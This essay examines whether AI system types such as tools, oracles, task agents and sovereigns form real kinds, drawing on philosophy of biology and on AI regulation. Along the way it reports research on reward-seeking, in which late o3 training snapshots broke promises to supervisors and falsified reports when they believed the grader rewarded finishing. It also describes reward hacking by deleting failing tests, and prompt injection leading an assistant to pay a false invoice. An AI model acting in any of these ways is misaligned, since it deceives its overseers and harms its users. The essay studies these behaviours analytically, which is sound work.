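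This is the sort of finding that would support a real kind. Systems picked out by their ability to reach distant goals turn out to share something else, and the proof gives the reason. But the change is less abrupt than it sounds. Let P be the true chance that an action has a certain result, and let n be the largest number of steps in the system's goals. If its failure rate relative to the best possible system is δ, the error in the extracted estimate of P is at most

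√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a fifty-fifty event and a system that always does as well as possible, the limit on the error is 0.71 with two steps. That guarantees nothing useful, because guessing 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5. The limit falls to 0.1 with 51 steps and 0.05 with 201. The theorem does separate one step from several, but the accuracy it guarantees improves only gradually as steps are added. This line also wouldn't separate tools from agents, since a route planner can plan routes to many distant destinations and contains a map.

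Experiments could look for a sharp change more directly. Researchers could take one system and increase a single quantity, such as how long it may work without approval, in small steps. At each step they would measure something that doesn't follow by definition from that increase, such as how often the system gets around a restriction its user has set. A sudden rise would be evidence of a boundary, especially if other systems showed it at about the same point.

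They would need to avoid jumps that come from the scoring. Suppose a system must get all 20 steps of a task right. If its reliability on each step rises from 90% to 99%, its success rate on the task rises from 12% to 82%. A plot of task success could make it look as if agency had suddenly arrived, although each step has only become somewhat more reliable. Arghal and colleagues measured the accuracy of individual moves and found that it declined gradually as the grids became larger and more cluttered.

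A real boundary would also require several behaviours to change together. If a system began to plan ahead at one level of independence, recover from its mistakes at another and resist interruption at a third, there would be no single point at which it became an agent.

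## Does a system's type predict anything, and does it last?

A group can be real without a sharp boundary or a common ancestor, as predators are. Lions, spiders and pike come from lines that independently began killing other animals, and a bear that lives mostly on berries is only partly a predator. Ecologists still make useful generalizations about predators, for instance that their numbers tend to rise and fall a little after those of their prey. The best case for treating tools, oracles, task agents and sovereigns as real kinds is that the members of each, like predators, share a role.

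### Predators, wings and money

According to Brigandt's *Natural Kinds in Evolution and Systematics*, body parts that share an ancestor have many similarities, as do animals that share one, such as spiders. Body parts that share only a function have fewer. Bird wings and insect wings both provide lift, but they differ in structure, development and partly in how they fly, since an insect's wing changes shape as it beats. Bird wings have a lot in common with bat wings because both are modified forelimbs.

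By this standard the types look weak. But Brigandt thinks that counting shared properties misses part of what makes a group important. Coins, banknotes and electronic bank balances have almost no material properties in common, yet economists can say how an increase in the money supply leads to inflation, whatever the money is made of. They can do this because money has stable relations with goods, prices and people's preferences. Predators have similarly stable relations with their prey.

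If the four types are kinds of this sort, their shared properties should lie in how systems relate to people. A pocket calculator and a chat model are both oracles, even though they have nothing in common inside. By definition, an oracle affects the world, and does any harm, only through somebody who reads its answer. People who use calculators, route planners and chatbots also seem to check them less once they have found them reliable, which doesn't follow from the definition.

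But it also seems true of people who supervise autopilots, which are not oracles. Brigandt objects similarly to the biologist Michael Ghiselin's claim that laws of nature unite the wings of pterosaurs, dragonflies and airplanes. The laws of mechanics apply to all of these wings, but also to nearly every other physical object. A generalization supports a kind only if it holds for the kind's members and fails for most other things.

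### What keeps the properties together?

Rieppel took his idea of a kind from the philosopher Richard Boyd. In this view, a kind is a cluster of properties that some cause keeps together. Boyd called the cause a homeostatic mechanism and the cluster a homeostatic property cluster. Interbreeding is one such cause in a species, because it keeps the members alike by spreading genes among them.

The account allows a kind to have vague boundaries and members that differ in regular ways. Brigandt notes that the shared property can be conditional, such as having a certain feature if the animal is a larva. A coding system that explains functions on one request and edits files on the next could therefore belong to a single kind, provided its behaviour in each mode was predictable. He also notes that, because the account is so flexible, calling something a property cluster tells us little unless we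 name the properties and the cause.

In 2015 the philosopher Matthew Slater objected that a kind does not need a cause that holds its properties together. People can make inferences from a kind because its properties occur together reliably enough that some of them predict the rest, and would still do so if circumstances changed a little. Physicists rely on an electron's mass and charge always occurring together, though they know of no mechanism that keeps them together. On Slater's view, oracles could be a kind even if nobody could explain why they were alike.

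This is convincing for electrons, which have behaved the same way for as long as anyone has measured them. Chat products based on large models have existed for about four years, and their makers revise them constantly. With so short a record, we could expect a cluster of properties to last mainly if we knew what produces it.

Design norms could produce a real kind of AI system, because engineers copy each other. For example, they share a standard for connecting models to tools. But a norm may disappear with the next release, and it often applies to both chatbots and agents.

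Product demand is a more promising explanation for why task agents share certain features. Customers who want errands done need a system that can use their accounts, remember what it has done and recover from mistakes, so developers have a reason to provide these features together. Similarly, sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies because that shape helps them swim. If demand is the main cause, task agents would be a kind for as long as customers kept wanting these features together.

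Training method could also make properties cluster, and its influence is deeper because it shapes what a model tends to do. But training acts on models, and a company may use the same model in both a chat window and an agent. A cluster produced by training could therefore include systems of several types and leave out other systems of those same types.

### How much follows from the definitions?

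Writers on AI safety expect various things of each type. Some of these expectations only restate the definition.

| Type | Expectation | Does it follow from the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | It has no motive to trick its user | No, because what the makers intended doesn't settle what training produced |
| Oracle | People can confine it easily | Mostly, because it only answers |
| Oracle | It may manipulate its users | No, because it would need a goal that manipulation served |
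| Task agent | It can do only limited harm per command | Partly, though one short command can delete a database |
| Sovereign | It will seek money, computing power and other resources | No, because that depends on its goals |
| Sovereign | Its makers must get its goals right before they start it | Mostly, because it acts without further orders |

The expectation about tools comes from Karnofsky. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) attributes both expectations about oracles to Bostrom. In one version of the second oracle expectation, an oracle might steer its users toward easy questions; in the other, it might prefer a simpler and more controlled world because that world would be easier to predict.

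Predictions that follow from a type's definition are safe but uninformative. More informative predictions depend on whether a system has goals and what they are, which its type often doesn't specify. Money and computing power would help with most far-reaching goals, so a sovereign with such goals would often have reason to seek them. But an oracle that cared about giving accurate answers would also have reason to want more computing power, and could ask its users for it. The automated trading system that a reader of Grace's summary listed as a sovereign makes money because its owners built it to, and nobody expects it to resist when they switch it off.

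A system's type is a slightly better predictor of how to supervise it. A person supervising an oracle can check each answer before using it, while a person supervising a task agent has to decide in advance which steps need approval. But type doesn't predict how much supervision a system needs, since a chatbot that advises on drug doses may need more than an agent that renames photographs.

Psychologists have argued over whether people store a typical example of a category or many individual ones. As Brigandt recounts, the philosopher Edouard Machery replied that the word "concept" covers several different mental structures, which psychologists would do better to study under separate names. "Oracle" may also need to be split into separate terms. Knowing whether a system has goals would help more in predicting manipulation than knowing whether it is an oracle.

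### Do tools turn into agents?

A type is also a poor basis for prediction if systems don't stay in it. Branwen argues that tools won't, for two reasons.

His first reason is economic. Requiring a person to approve every action limits speed, and the incentive to remove that person grows as the tool improves. Suppose a tool takes ten minutes to write some code and a programmer takes ten minutes to check it. Removing the programmer would cut the total from twenty minutes to ten, making the process twice as fast. If a better tool writes the code in one minute, removing the programmer would cut the total from eleven minutes to one, making the process eleven times as fast.

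Branwen illustrates this with "advanced chess", in which people and computers play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked among moves the computer suggested. From about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

His second reason is that acting helps a system think, because a system that can choose what to read, how long to calculate and which experiment to run will learn more from the same effort. Similarly, a medical trial that may stop as soon as the evidence is clear can often finish with a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs.

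Branwen adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so its options include all of a tool's. If U is the score a system tries to maximize, then

max U over answers and actions ≥ max U over answers alone

He says the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useful and must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. The inequality also depends on a condition he doesn't state, that U measures what the user wants. Suppose U is the share of tests a program passes. A system that can only propose code has to propose a program that works, but a system with access to the files could delete the tests that fail. It would score at least as well and leave its user worse off. The proof shows that agents can match tools on U, which may not be what buyers care about.

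Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) argues that a superintelligent tool would have many of the dangers of an agent without ever becoming one. Its best plans would be long sequences of technical steps that nobody could judge, so people would depend on its summaries. Specifying what makes a summary good would be nearly as hard as specifying an agent's goals. If the tool ranked plans by how well they would turn out, it would also favour plans that people wouldn't want to stop halfway, and plans that brought people back to it for more advice. Armstrong still considered a tool slightly safer than a free agent, but he doubted that anyone would build one for complicated work, because research and experiments suit an agent better.

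Several readers replied, and one thought Karnofsky had meant a weaker system whose reasoning people could inspect. That was a fair reading in 2012, but the most capable systems since then have been large neural networks, which people can inspect only in part.

Another reader argued that a tool only reports which plan would score highest and doesn't try to bring about a high score. This reply is better, but it depends on how the designers define the score. If they score a plan by what would happen if somebody carried it out, making the plan more attractive doesn't raise its score. If they score it by what would happen once people had read it, a plan can win because it is persuasive. Designers can choose the first definition, so Armstrong's problem affects some tools but not others.

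Branwen grants that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about hacking may slow the move to agents. He thinks the pressure will remain.

### Chat products from 2022 to 2026

His essay predates chat products based on large language models, so their history is a reasonable test of it. OpenAI's products changed as follows.

| Date | Product | What it could do | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Answer | Oracle |
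| March 2023 | ChatGPT with plugins | Search the web, run code and call other companies' services during a conversation | Oracle with some actions |
| January 2025 | Operator | Carry out errands in a web browser | Task agent |
| September 2026 | Dots | Browse, send email and buy things through a user's accounts, sometimes on its own initiative | Between task agent and sovereign |

*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026) describes Dots as personal agents that can act proactively. OpenAI first offered them to its higher-paying customers, then opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026. Operator had cost $200 a month at launch. A Dot that acts without a command fails the test for a task agent, which is that it waits for commands. It doesn't clearly pass the test for a sovereign either, because its goals are its user's errands.

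The products quickly moved in the direction Branwen predicted. Anyone who had classified ChatGPT as an oracle in 2022 and planned around that would have needed to start again within a few months. The history is weaker evidence for his explanation, that competition drives the change, because models also became much more capable over the same period. Developers may have sold oracles in 2022 only because agents didn't work yet. Either explanation would account for the table, and they differ mainly on what happens to customers who have both products. If Branwen's explanation is right, those customers should gradually stop using the one that only answers.

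So far, the newer products have kept the older type as one of their modes. A ChatGPT subscriber can still ask a question and get an answer, and Claude Code still has its chatbot-like planning mode. Because the products have also added new modes, the type of a single use has lasted better than the type of the product.

The second argument, that acting improves thinking, fits OpenAI's Deep Research well. This oracle writes its reports by searching the web, reading what it finds and deciding what to look for next. It is a better oracle because part of it works like an agent. But browsing weakens one of the few expectations that seemed to follow from the definition of an oracle, that it is easy to confine. A system that browses sends requests to other people's computers, and a hostile page can mislead it before it answers.

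### Pleasing the grader

Training method was the other possible cause, and by late 2026 researchers had begun to measure its effects. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A model could learn to do the task, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

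Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second habit reward-seeking. It differs from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing program that hacked its reward by steering a boat in circles to collect points, though it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model that refrains from cheating only because it expects the grader to notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

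To separate the two motives, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. One copy read that OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in code while the company's leadership prefers single ones, and the other copy read the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred and never how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example. Both copies then wrote code. If R is the rate of double quotation marks, the measure is

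gap = logit R(grader prefers double) − logit R(grader prefers single)

where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

The documents had to describe two parties with conflicting preferences. An earlier version described only one party's preference, and it failed because models assumed that the others shared it. To check the final method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please the leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every test. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

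They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late snapshots, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps in comparisons without the grader changed little. The growth was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

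Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The percentages below are the published results, and the last column is a new calculation from them.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
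|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern. The snapshots come from an old model and never had the safety training that released products get, so the percentages don't describe anything people use now. The comparison is still informative because the early and late snapshots behaved very differently, even though they were the same type of system and did the same job with the same tools.

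Training that rewarded cheating also had an effect. In one comparison, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that outside researchers had trained to hack its rewards. The shift increased less in another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this result. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published snapshots from before and after such training, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, but it suggests that "trained by reinforcement learning" is too broad a category to predict reward-seeking.

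### How training spreads traits together

Boyd's account asks for a cause that makes properties occur together, and selection during training is one. Animal breeders know the effect. When they select for one trait, others that happen to go with it become more common as well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same equation describes breeding and reinforcement learning. George Price published it for evolutionary biology in 1970. Let s be how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. If the way of scoring the trait stays fixed, the average level of the trait changes by

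ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose a model's answers are either correct or wrong, and either long-winded or brief. The grader rewards only correctness. One training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and that of each wrong answer by 0.8.

| Answer | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long-winded | 30% | 36% |
| Correct, brief | 20% | 24% |
| Wrong, long-winded | 10% | 8% |
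| Wrong, brief | 40% | 32% |

The share of long-winded answers rises from 40% to 44%, although the grader did not score length. This rise equals the covariance of ω and s, which is 0.04.

Soubki and colleagues checked the equation in a small simulated system. Under the same reward, traits positively correlated with quality spread, and traits negatively correlated with it declined. The researchers also trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included somebody's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correctness. The equation closely tracked how the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed during training.

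The equation describes any trait, and researchers have also studied which traits training favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They confirmed it on several training set-ups. One of its predictions is that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

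A simplified example suggests why. Suppose a developer splits 1,000 training steps evenly across 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment has 100 chances to be useful, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards has 1,000. If the developer uses 100 environments instead, the trick has only 10 chances and the habit still has 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough.

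If these results hold up, models with long and varied training against automatic graders could form a property cluster in Boyd's sense, with a cause that researchers can specify. The cluster would not match any of the four types. It would include the model behind a chat window if the same model also carried out tasks as an agent, but would exclude an agent built by adding a loop to a model without such training. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests more generally that a better vocabulary for language models might correspond to how training works.

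### Does training predict behaviour better than type?

Nobody seems to have directly compared how much training and type each affect behaviour. A fair comparison would take models from two training methods, put each in a chat window and in an agent, and measure how much of the variation in some behaviour each factor explained. The o3 snapshots supply half of this, because training varied while the type stayed the same. The other half would be a test of the same weights in different types of system. Type might matter a good deal. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could think about graders during agentic tasks, which resemble its training, but not during ordinary chat.

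Training also leaves a lot undetermined. Zhong (2026) trained one small model 60 times in a toy project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, and let it choose its own rewards. Every run started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order. The results ranged from models that claimed humanlike feelings to one that praised its own answers as deserving full marks. Letting a model grade its own work is an extreme case, since a normal grader would push all the runs the same way.

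On present evidence, training is a better guide than type to what a system will try to do, but type is the better guide to what it can do. For example, an inspector should ask how developers trained a model to find out whether it would break a promise to get a higher score, and what the system around it allows to find out whether it could also delete the evidence.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues have tried to design a non-agent whose training would keep it from becoming an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this system Scientist AI. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Both would track their uncertainty.

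A Scientist AI would differ from a chatbot mainly in what its training rewards. Developers train chatbots to imitate people's writing and then to please people, while a Scientist AI would learn to explain what it observes. If its data contained the sentence "this medicine is harmless", it would look for the most likely reason somebody wrote that, instead of learning to repeat the claim. The reason might be that the medicine is harmless or that the writer was selling it.

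Of the four types, a Scientist AI would be both a tool and an oracle. It would be a better candidate for a real kind than either, because Bengio and his colleagues name a single cause, the way it is trained, that should make it give honest probabilities, have no preference about what happens in the world and ignore what its users hope to hear. Researchers could test this with the method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3. They would give two copies of the system opposite beliefs about which answers a grader prefers, and both copies should still give the same probabilities.

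One objection is that the system may acquire goals anyway. Armstrong suspected that a superintelligent AI might need goals at some point in its development, and people would then have to be sure they had removed those goals. Designers can specify a training objective, but they can't predict from it everything a large network will learn.

An accurate prediction can also influence the outcome it predicts. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If the system announces that the bank is sound, they leave their money there and the bank survives. Either answer would come true, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the system gives. Its designers could avoid this by asking it what would happen if nobody read its answer, but people usually want to know what will happen when they do read it.

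A system that only explains would have to compete with systems that act, which is the problem Branwen described. Bengio and his colleagues partly answer this by proposing that a Scientist AI could supervise agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the probability was too high. However, the combined system is an agent, and the estimate has to be quick enough to avoid reintroducing the delay that made people want to remove the human.

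Somebody could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by adding Tallinn's loop. The product would change type, but its weights would stay the same. If training had left those weights without goals, every copy would still have none, and the only far-reaching goal in the new system would be the one its owner typed in.

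## Can the types be useful without being real?

Weeds come from dozens of plant families and have little in common except that they grow where somebody doesn't want them. They aren't a clade and probably wouldn't form a cluster either, but gardeners still need the word. Tools, oracles, task agents and sovereigns might be similarly useful categories for people who have to choose a design, plan supervision or write a law.

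Some philosophers think much of scientific classification works like this too. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré defended promiscuous realism, the view that living things can be grouped in many ways that cut across one another, and that several of these groupings can reflect real similarities although none is the single correct one. Botanists used to put onions and garlic in the lily family, a grouping that doesn't help a cook. Dupré considered the cook's categories as legitimate as the botanist's.

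Taylor (2019), in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, illustrates a similar view with a school photographer who groups children by height and a school cook who groups them by what they can eat. The cook may put together two children whom the photographer separates, and neither grouping is better.

Biologists' purposes can conflict in the same way. Bears on three Alaskan islands descend from female polar bears and male brown bears, and can breed with both. If a species is a group that can exchange genes, the island bears are the same species as polar bears and brown bears. If a species is a lineage adapted to one way of life, they belong only with brown bears. Taylor argues that biologists need both groupings. They have to consider all the populations that could have interbred when explaining why the island bears have brown fur but mitochondrial DNA (which passes down the female line) like a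 polar bear's. They should leave the island bears out when explaining how white fur helps bears in the Arctic.

A similar pluralism about AI would let a supervisor classify a chat window and a coding agent as different types, even though both run on the same weights. Someone tracing an odd preference through those weights could classify them as the same type.

### Does anything go?

Realists worry that pluralism lets in any grouping somebody finds handy. The philosopher Marc Ereshefsky and the biologist Michael Ghiselin both raised objections of this sort. Taylor answers that a classification has to succeed at its own purpose and that no rival may serve that purpose better. Astrologers class the Sun and Moon as planets to predict people's lives, but the classification fails at that purpose. Doctors have long grouped cancers by the organ where they start. If grouping them by molecular profile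 guides treatment better, as some researchers propose, doctors should drop the older grouping when they choose treatments.

These conditions exclude classifications that fail at their purpose, but not those that succeed trivially. An alphabetical index of AI products is excellent for finding a name, but nobody would say that the products beginning with C are a kind. Ereshefsky and Reydon later addressed this problem in *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, which requires a classification to serve its purpose because of how the world is, not merely because of how people think about it. The index works because people agreed on the order of the alphabet, whereas a grouping of tumours, if it works, does so because of something in the tumours.

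Ereshefsky and Reydon set a looser standard than the one applied to the types so far, which required members to share further properties for a reason somebody can state. They point out that microbiologists choose genetic markers that reliably identify the same bacteria, whether or not the markers explain anything the bacteria do. Biologists who map the tree of life may separate two populations that split recently and are still almost identical, although a classification meant for prediction would group them together.

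A realist could reply that whatever makes a classification work is the real kind, and that we use the purpose only to decide where to look for it. The two sides would then disagree more about whether to call the groups real than about which ones to keep.

"Tool" is a harder case, because its definition depends on what the makers intended. Ereshefsky and Reydon don't reject a category just because it depends on people's minds, as many categories in the social and medical sciences do. But if a regulator uses "tool" to identify systems that need little supervision, the category will work only if the makers' intentions predict well what the systems do.

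Ingo Brigandt, who compared kinds to money, has since argued that philosophers should study each kind together with people's aims in naming it, which may be environmental, ethical or political as well as scientific. His examples include race, gender and psychiatric diagnoses, where a definition can affect how others treat a person. The US Endangered Species Act is a simpler example. It lets officials protect a distinct population of a vertebrate as if it were a whole species, because the law exists to save animals, not to describe evolution. Officials must still correctly identify which animals belong to that population.

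### Classes for planners

The *Strategic AGI typology* on Arbital, where Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of the pages on AI, classifies systems for a stated purpose. It separates systems that can do different things, that people could build only in different circumstances, or that are desirable only under certain assumptions. It isn't presented as complete, and it leaves out tools.

One of Arbital's four classes is the autonomous AGI, which neither needs nor accepts further direction. Arbital rates it as the hardest to build safely but the one with the least moral hazard, presumably because nobody can give it selfish orders once it is running. A task-directed AGI is easier to build safely, because its makers don't have to work out in advance what would be good for everyone, but it has more moral hazard, because whoever gives the orders gains a great deal of power. The other two classes are the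 oracle and the "known-algorithm non-self-improving agent", whose makers understand every algorithm in it.

These classes overlap, since a known-algorithm agent could also take limited orders. The overlap does no harm in a checklist, though it would be a fault in a family tree. A child on the school cook's list can be both vegetarian and allergic to nuts. Planners need to know which options depend on which assumptions. If nobody can specify good long-run goals, planners should rule out an autonomous AGI. If they don't trust the people who would give the orders, a task-directed AGI looks worse.

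Taylor's conditions apply to this typology too, and parts of it are now out of date. One company can now use the same weights in an oracle and a task agent, so the two no longer require different circumstances to build. The known-algorithm class excludes today's leading models, because nobody fully understands the algorithms that training has produced in them. For anyone planning around those models, the class describes an approach that developers didn't take.

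The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo has also defended the distinction between oracles, genies and sovereigns as really useful. He thought he and probably many others had avoided it mainly because "genie" sounds unacademic. Somebody replied that a genie resembles an "act-based agent", Paul Christiano's term for an AI that chooses each action based on what its user would want in the short term. Ngo agreed but disliked that name too, because such an agent may perform many acts in a row. The exchange is modest evidence for his view, because the old category helped two people see what a newer proposal had in common with Bostrom's.

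A member of Grace's reading group objected to discussing safety by caste at all, arguing that AIs will differ along many dimensions and that more capable AIs will need more sophisticated restrictions. The reader granted that type names can help explain the dimensions by supplying typical examples.

Ngo and the reader had different uses for the names in mind. The names can help people tell proposals apart in conversation, even if products don't form clusters. But someone who has to set restrictions needs to know how much harm a system could do, and the name "oracle" doesn't indicate this, because it covers both a pocket calculator and a model that could explain how to make nerve gas.

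### Where rules draw the line

To turn a dimension into a rule, somebody has to choose the point at which a duty begins. Engineers and lawmakers have chosen such points on several grounds.

| Rule | What it goes by | Where the line falls | Why there |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE levels for self-driving cars | Who does which part of the driving | Above all, between Levels 2 and 3 | The driver may stop watching the road |
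| EU AI Act, for uses | The purpose the provider intends | At a list of uses, such as hiring and credit | Mistakes there can damage people's safety or rights |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Computation used in training | Above 10²⁵ operations | Computation is a rough guide to capability |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (a US bill) | Capabilities | At any one "precursor" trait | The trait "could lead to" superintelligence |

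The engineering society SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver doesn't have to watch the road but has to take over when the car signals. At Level 4 the car can also reach a safe stop without help. The levels don't measure driving ability. An early Level 3 system from Mercedes worked only on certain motorways at low speed, while many Level 2 systems handle motorways at full speed. Driving ability is continuous, but the line between Levels 2 and 3 marks a real change in the driver's duties, because a person either has to watch the road or doesn't.

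SAE assigns levels to features rather than whole cars. The same approach would suit a coding assistant that has both a planning mode and an unsupervised mode. The weakness of this approach is that a feature's level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do. In 2020 Tesla told California's vehicle regulator that the city-driving software in its "Full Self-Driving" package was Level 2. The state's rules for autonomous vehicles begin at Level 3, so by Tesla's account they didn't apply, even though the software could steer a car through junctions.

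The EU AI Act mostly classifies AI systems by use. It bans some practices, places heavy duties on high-risk uses, requires disclosure for others and imposes almost no duties on the rest. A model is high-risk when used to rank job applicants but not when used to write birthday poems. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from those duties if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. This is close to an exemption for tools, but it depends on what the system contributes to a decision, not on whether it is called a tool.

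An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. It also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. Lawmakers can add to a list of uses when they notice a new harm, but by then some people have usually suffered it.

For general-purpose models, the Act presumes "systemic risk" once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nothing special happens to a model at that point. Developers can estimate the amount of computation before training, which they can't do for most capabilities. But as methods improve, developers can get the same ability from less computation, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold.

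Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar use the same number in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would pause work on systems trained with at least that much computation until a new federal department had set rules. It would also permanently ban systems that beat people in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. In their own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar set a lower threshold, including systems that only "match" people across a broad range of tasks.

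The ban also covers precursors. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six traits, any one of which makes a system a precursor. They include being able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and being able to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify its own functions.

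*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* explains why lawmakers might target precursors. A law that defines forbidden AI as whatever leads to human extinction can't be enforced in time. The essay recommends following nuclear treaties, which banned concrete precursors, and warns that companies will exploit vague definitions. Sanders and Casar's list would allow action before any harm, but several of its traits are vague. For example, a poker program might count as able to deceive people, depending on the wording.

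Reason objects that models already in use have some of these traits, since the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. What counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable even with a measurement. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help. According to Reason, "automate" requires no such judgement. But the computer scientist Narayanan distinguishes between delegating a task to AI, automating the task, and automating a whole process. A model that wrote all of a laboratory's code could automate thousands of tasks and still leave people to decide what to try next.

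Narayanan thinks a closed loop, in which AI improves AI with no people involved, is a better target for regulation than computing power, superintelligence or harm. This boundary, like the one between SAE Levels 2 and 3, marks the point where a person is no longer involved.

### A tool after an update

A rule that relied on the word "tool" alone would depend on who was using the word. Roll Call reported that President Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, notes that the term already had a technical meaning. An email program's spam filter would count as superintelligence in the president's sense, though it falls far short of what Sanders and Casar mean by the word.

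Suppose a law requires outside safety tests for AI products but exempts tools, defined as products designed and sold to aid a human user. A company sells an email assistant under this exemption. The assistant drafts replies, and the user reads each one before sending it. If it writes a million drafts a day, one in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and users catch nine out of ten of these, then about 100 emails with serious mistakes go out every day.

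An update then lets the assistant send its replies and pay invoices by itself. The same model makes mistakes at the same rate, but nobody reads the drafts, so 1,000 bad emails go out. The worst case has changed even more. Before the update, a stranger's email with hidden instructions could produce only an odd draft for the user to delete, but now it might get the assistant to pay a false invoice.

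The exemption still applies because the makers still intend to help people with their email. They needn't be dishonest, and Bostrom's definition of a tool wouldn't clearly exclude the new version.

A rule based on measured properties would instead depend on what the assistant can do between human approvals. For example, it could require tests for any product that can take more than 10 actions affecting other people, or spend more than $100, without approval. Regulators would apply the rule to every release, in the most powerful setting a customer can switch on.

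| Version of the assistant | Exempt as a "tool"? | Exempt by measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies | Yes | Yes, because it takes no actions |
| Sends 50 replies after one click | Yes | Depends on what counts as approval |
| Sends replies and pays invoices of up to $500 | Yes | No |

Measurement detects the update but makes the rule harder to understand. Customers and small developers have a rough idea of what a tool is, but this rule needs definitions of an action, an approval and an effect on other people. If a user clicks "send all" on fifty emails without reading them, it isn't obvious whether she has approved them. The limit of 10 actions is also somewhat arbitrary, and moving it would reclassify some products, as moving the cutoff from 6 to 7 did in Wissuchek and Zschech's typology. Developers would also have to pay for a check at every release, even if the release changed nothing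 important.

Companies can also design products to stay below the cutoffs. The 1994 US ban on assault weapons covered some guns by name and others by their features. A rifle with a detachable magazine was illegal if it had two features from a list that included bayonet mounts and flash suppressors. Manufacturers removed the features and went on selling very similar rifles. A rule based on a spending limit is harder to evade this way, because a company that lowers the limit to $99 to avoid the tests also reduces how much can be lost to a false invoice.

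Lawmakers could try to anticipate updates instead. Sanders and Casar include systems that "can easily be modified" to reach human performance. But a programmer can write Tallinn's loop in a few lines of code, so a law that used the same words about the ability to act would cover nearly every chat model, and hardly any language model could qualify as a tool.

Another option is to classify systems by size. Representative Ted Lieu has argued for an AI "kill switch" bill on the grounds that "we are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", which is roughly the difference between an oracle and a task agent. But the bill's limits don't depend on that difference. According to his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, it would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500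 million a year from them. Accountants can easily check those figures, but the bill could cover a large company's chatbot that only answers questions and miss the email assistant if a small company had built it cheaply.

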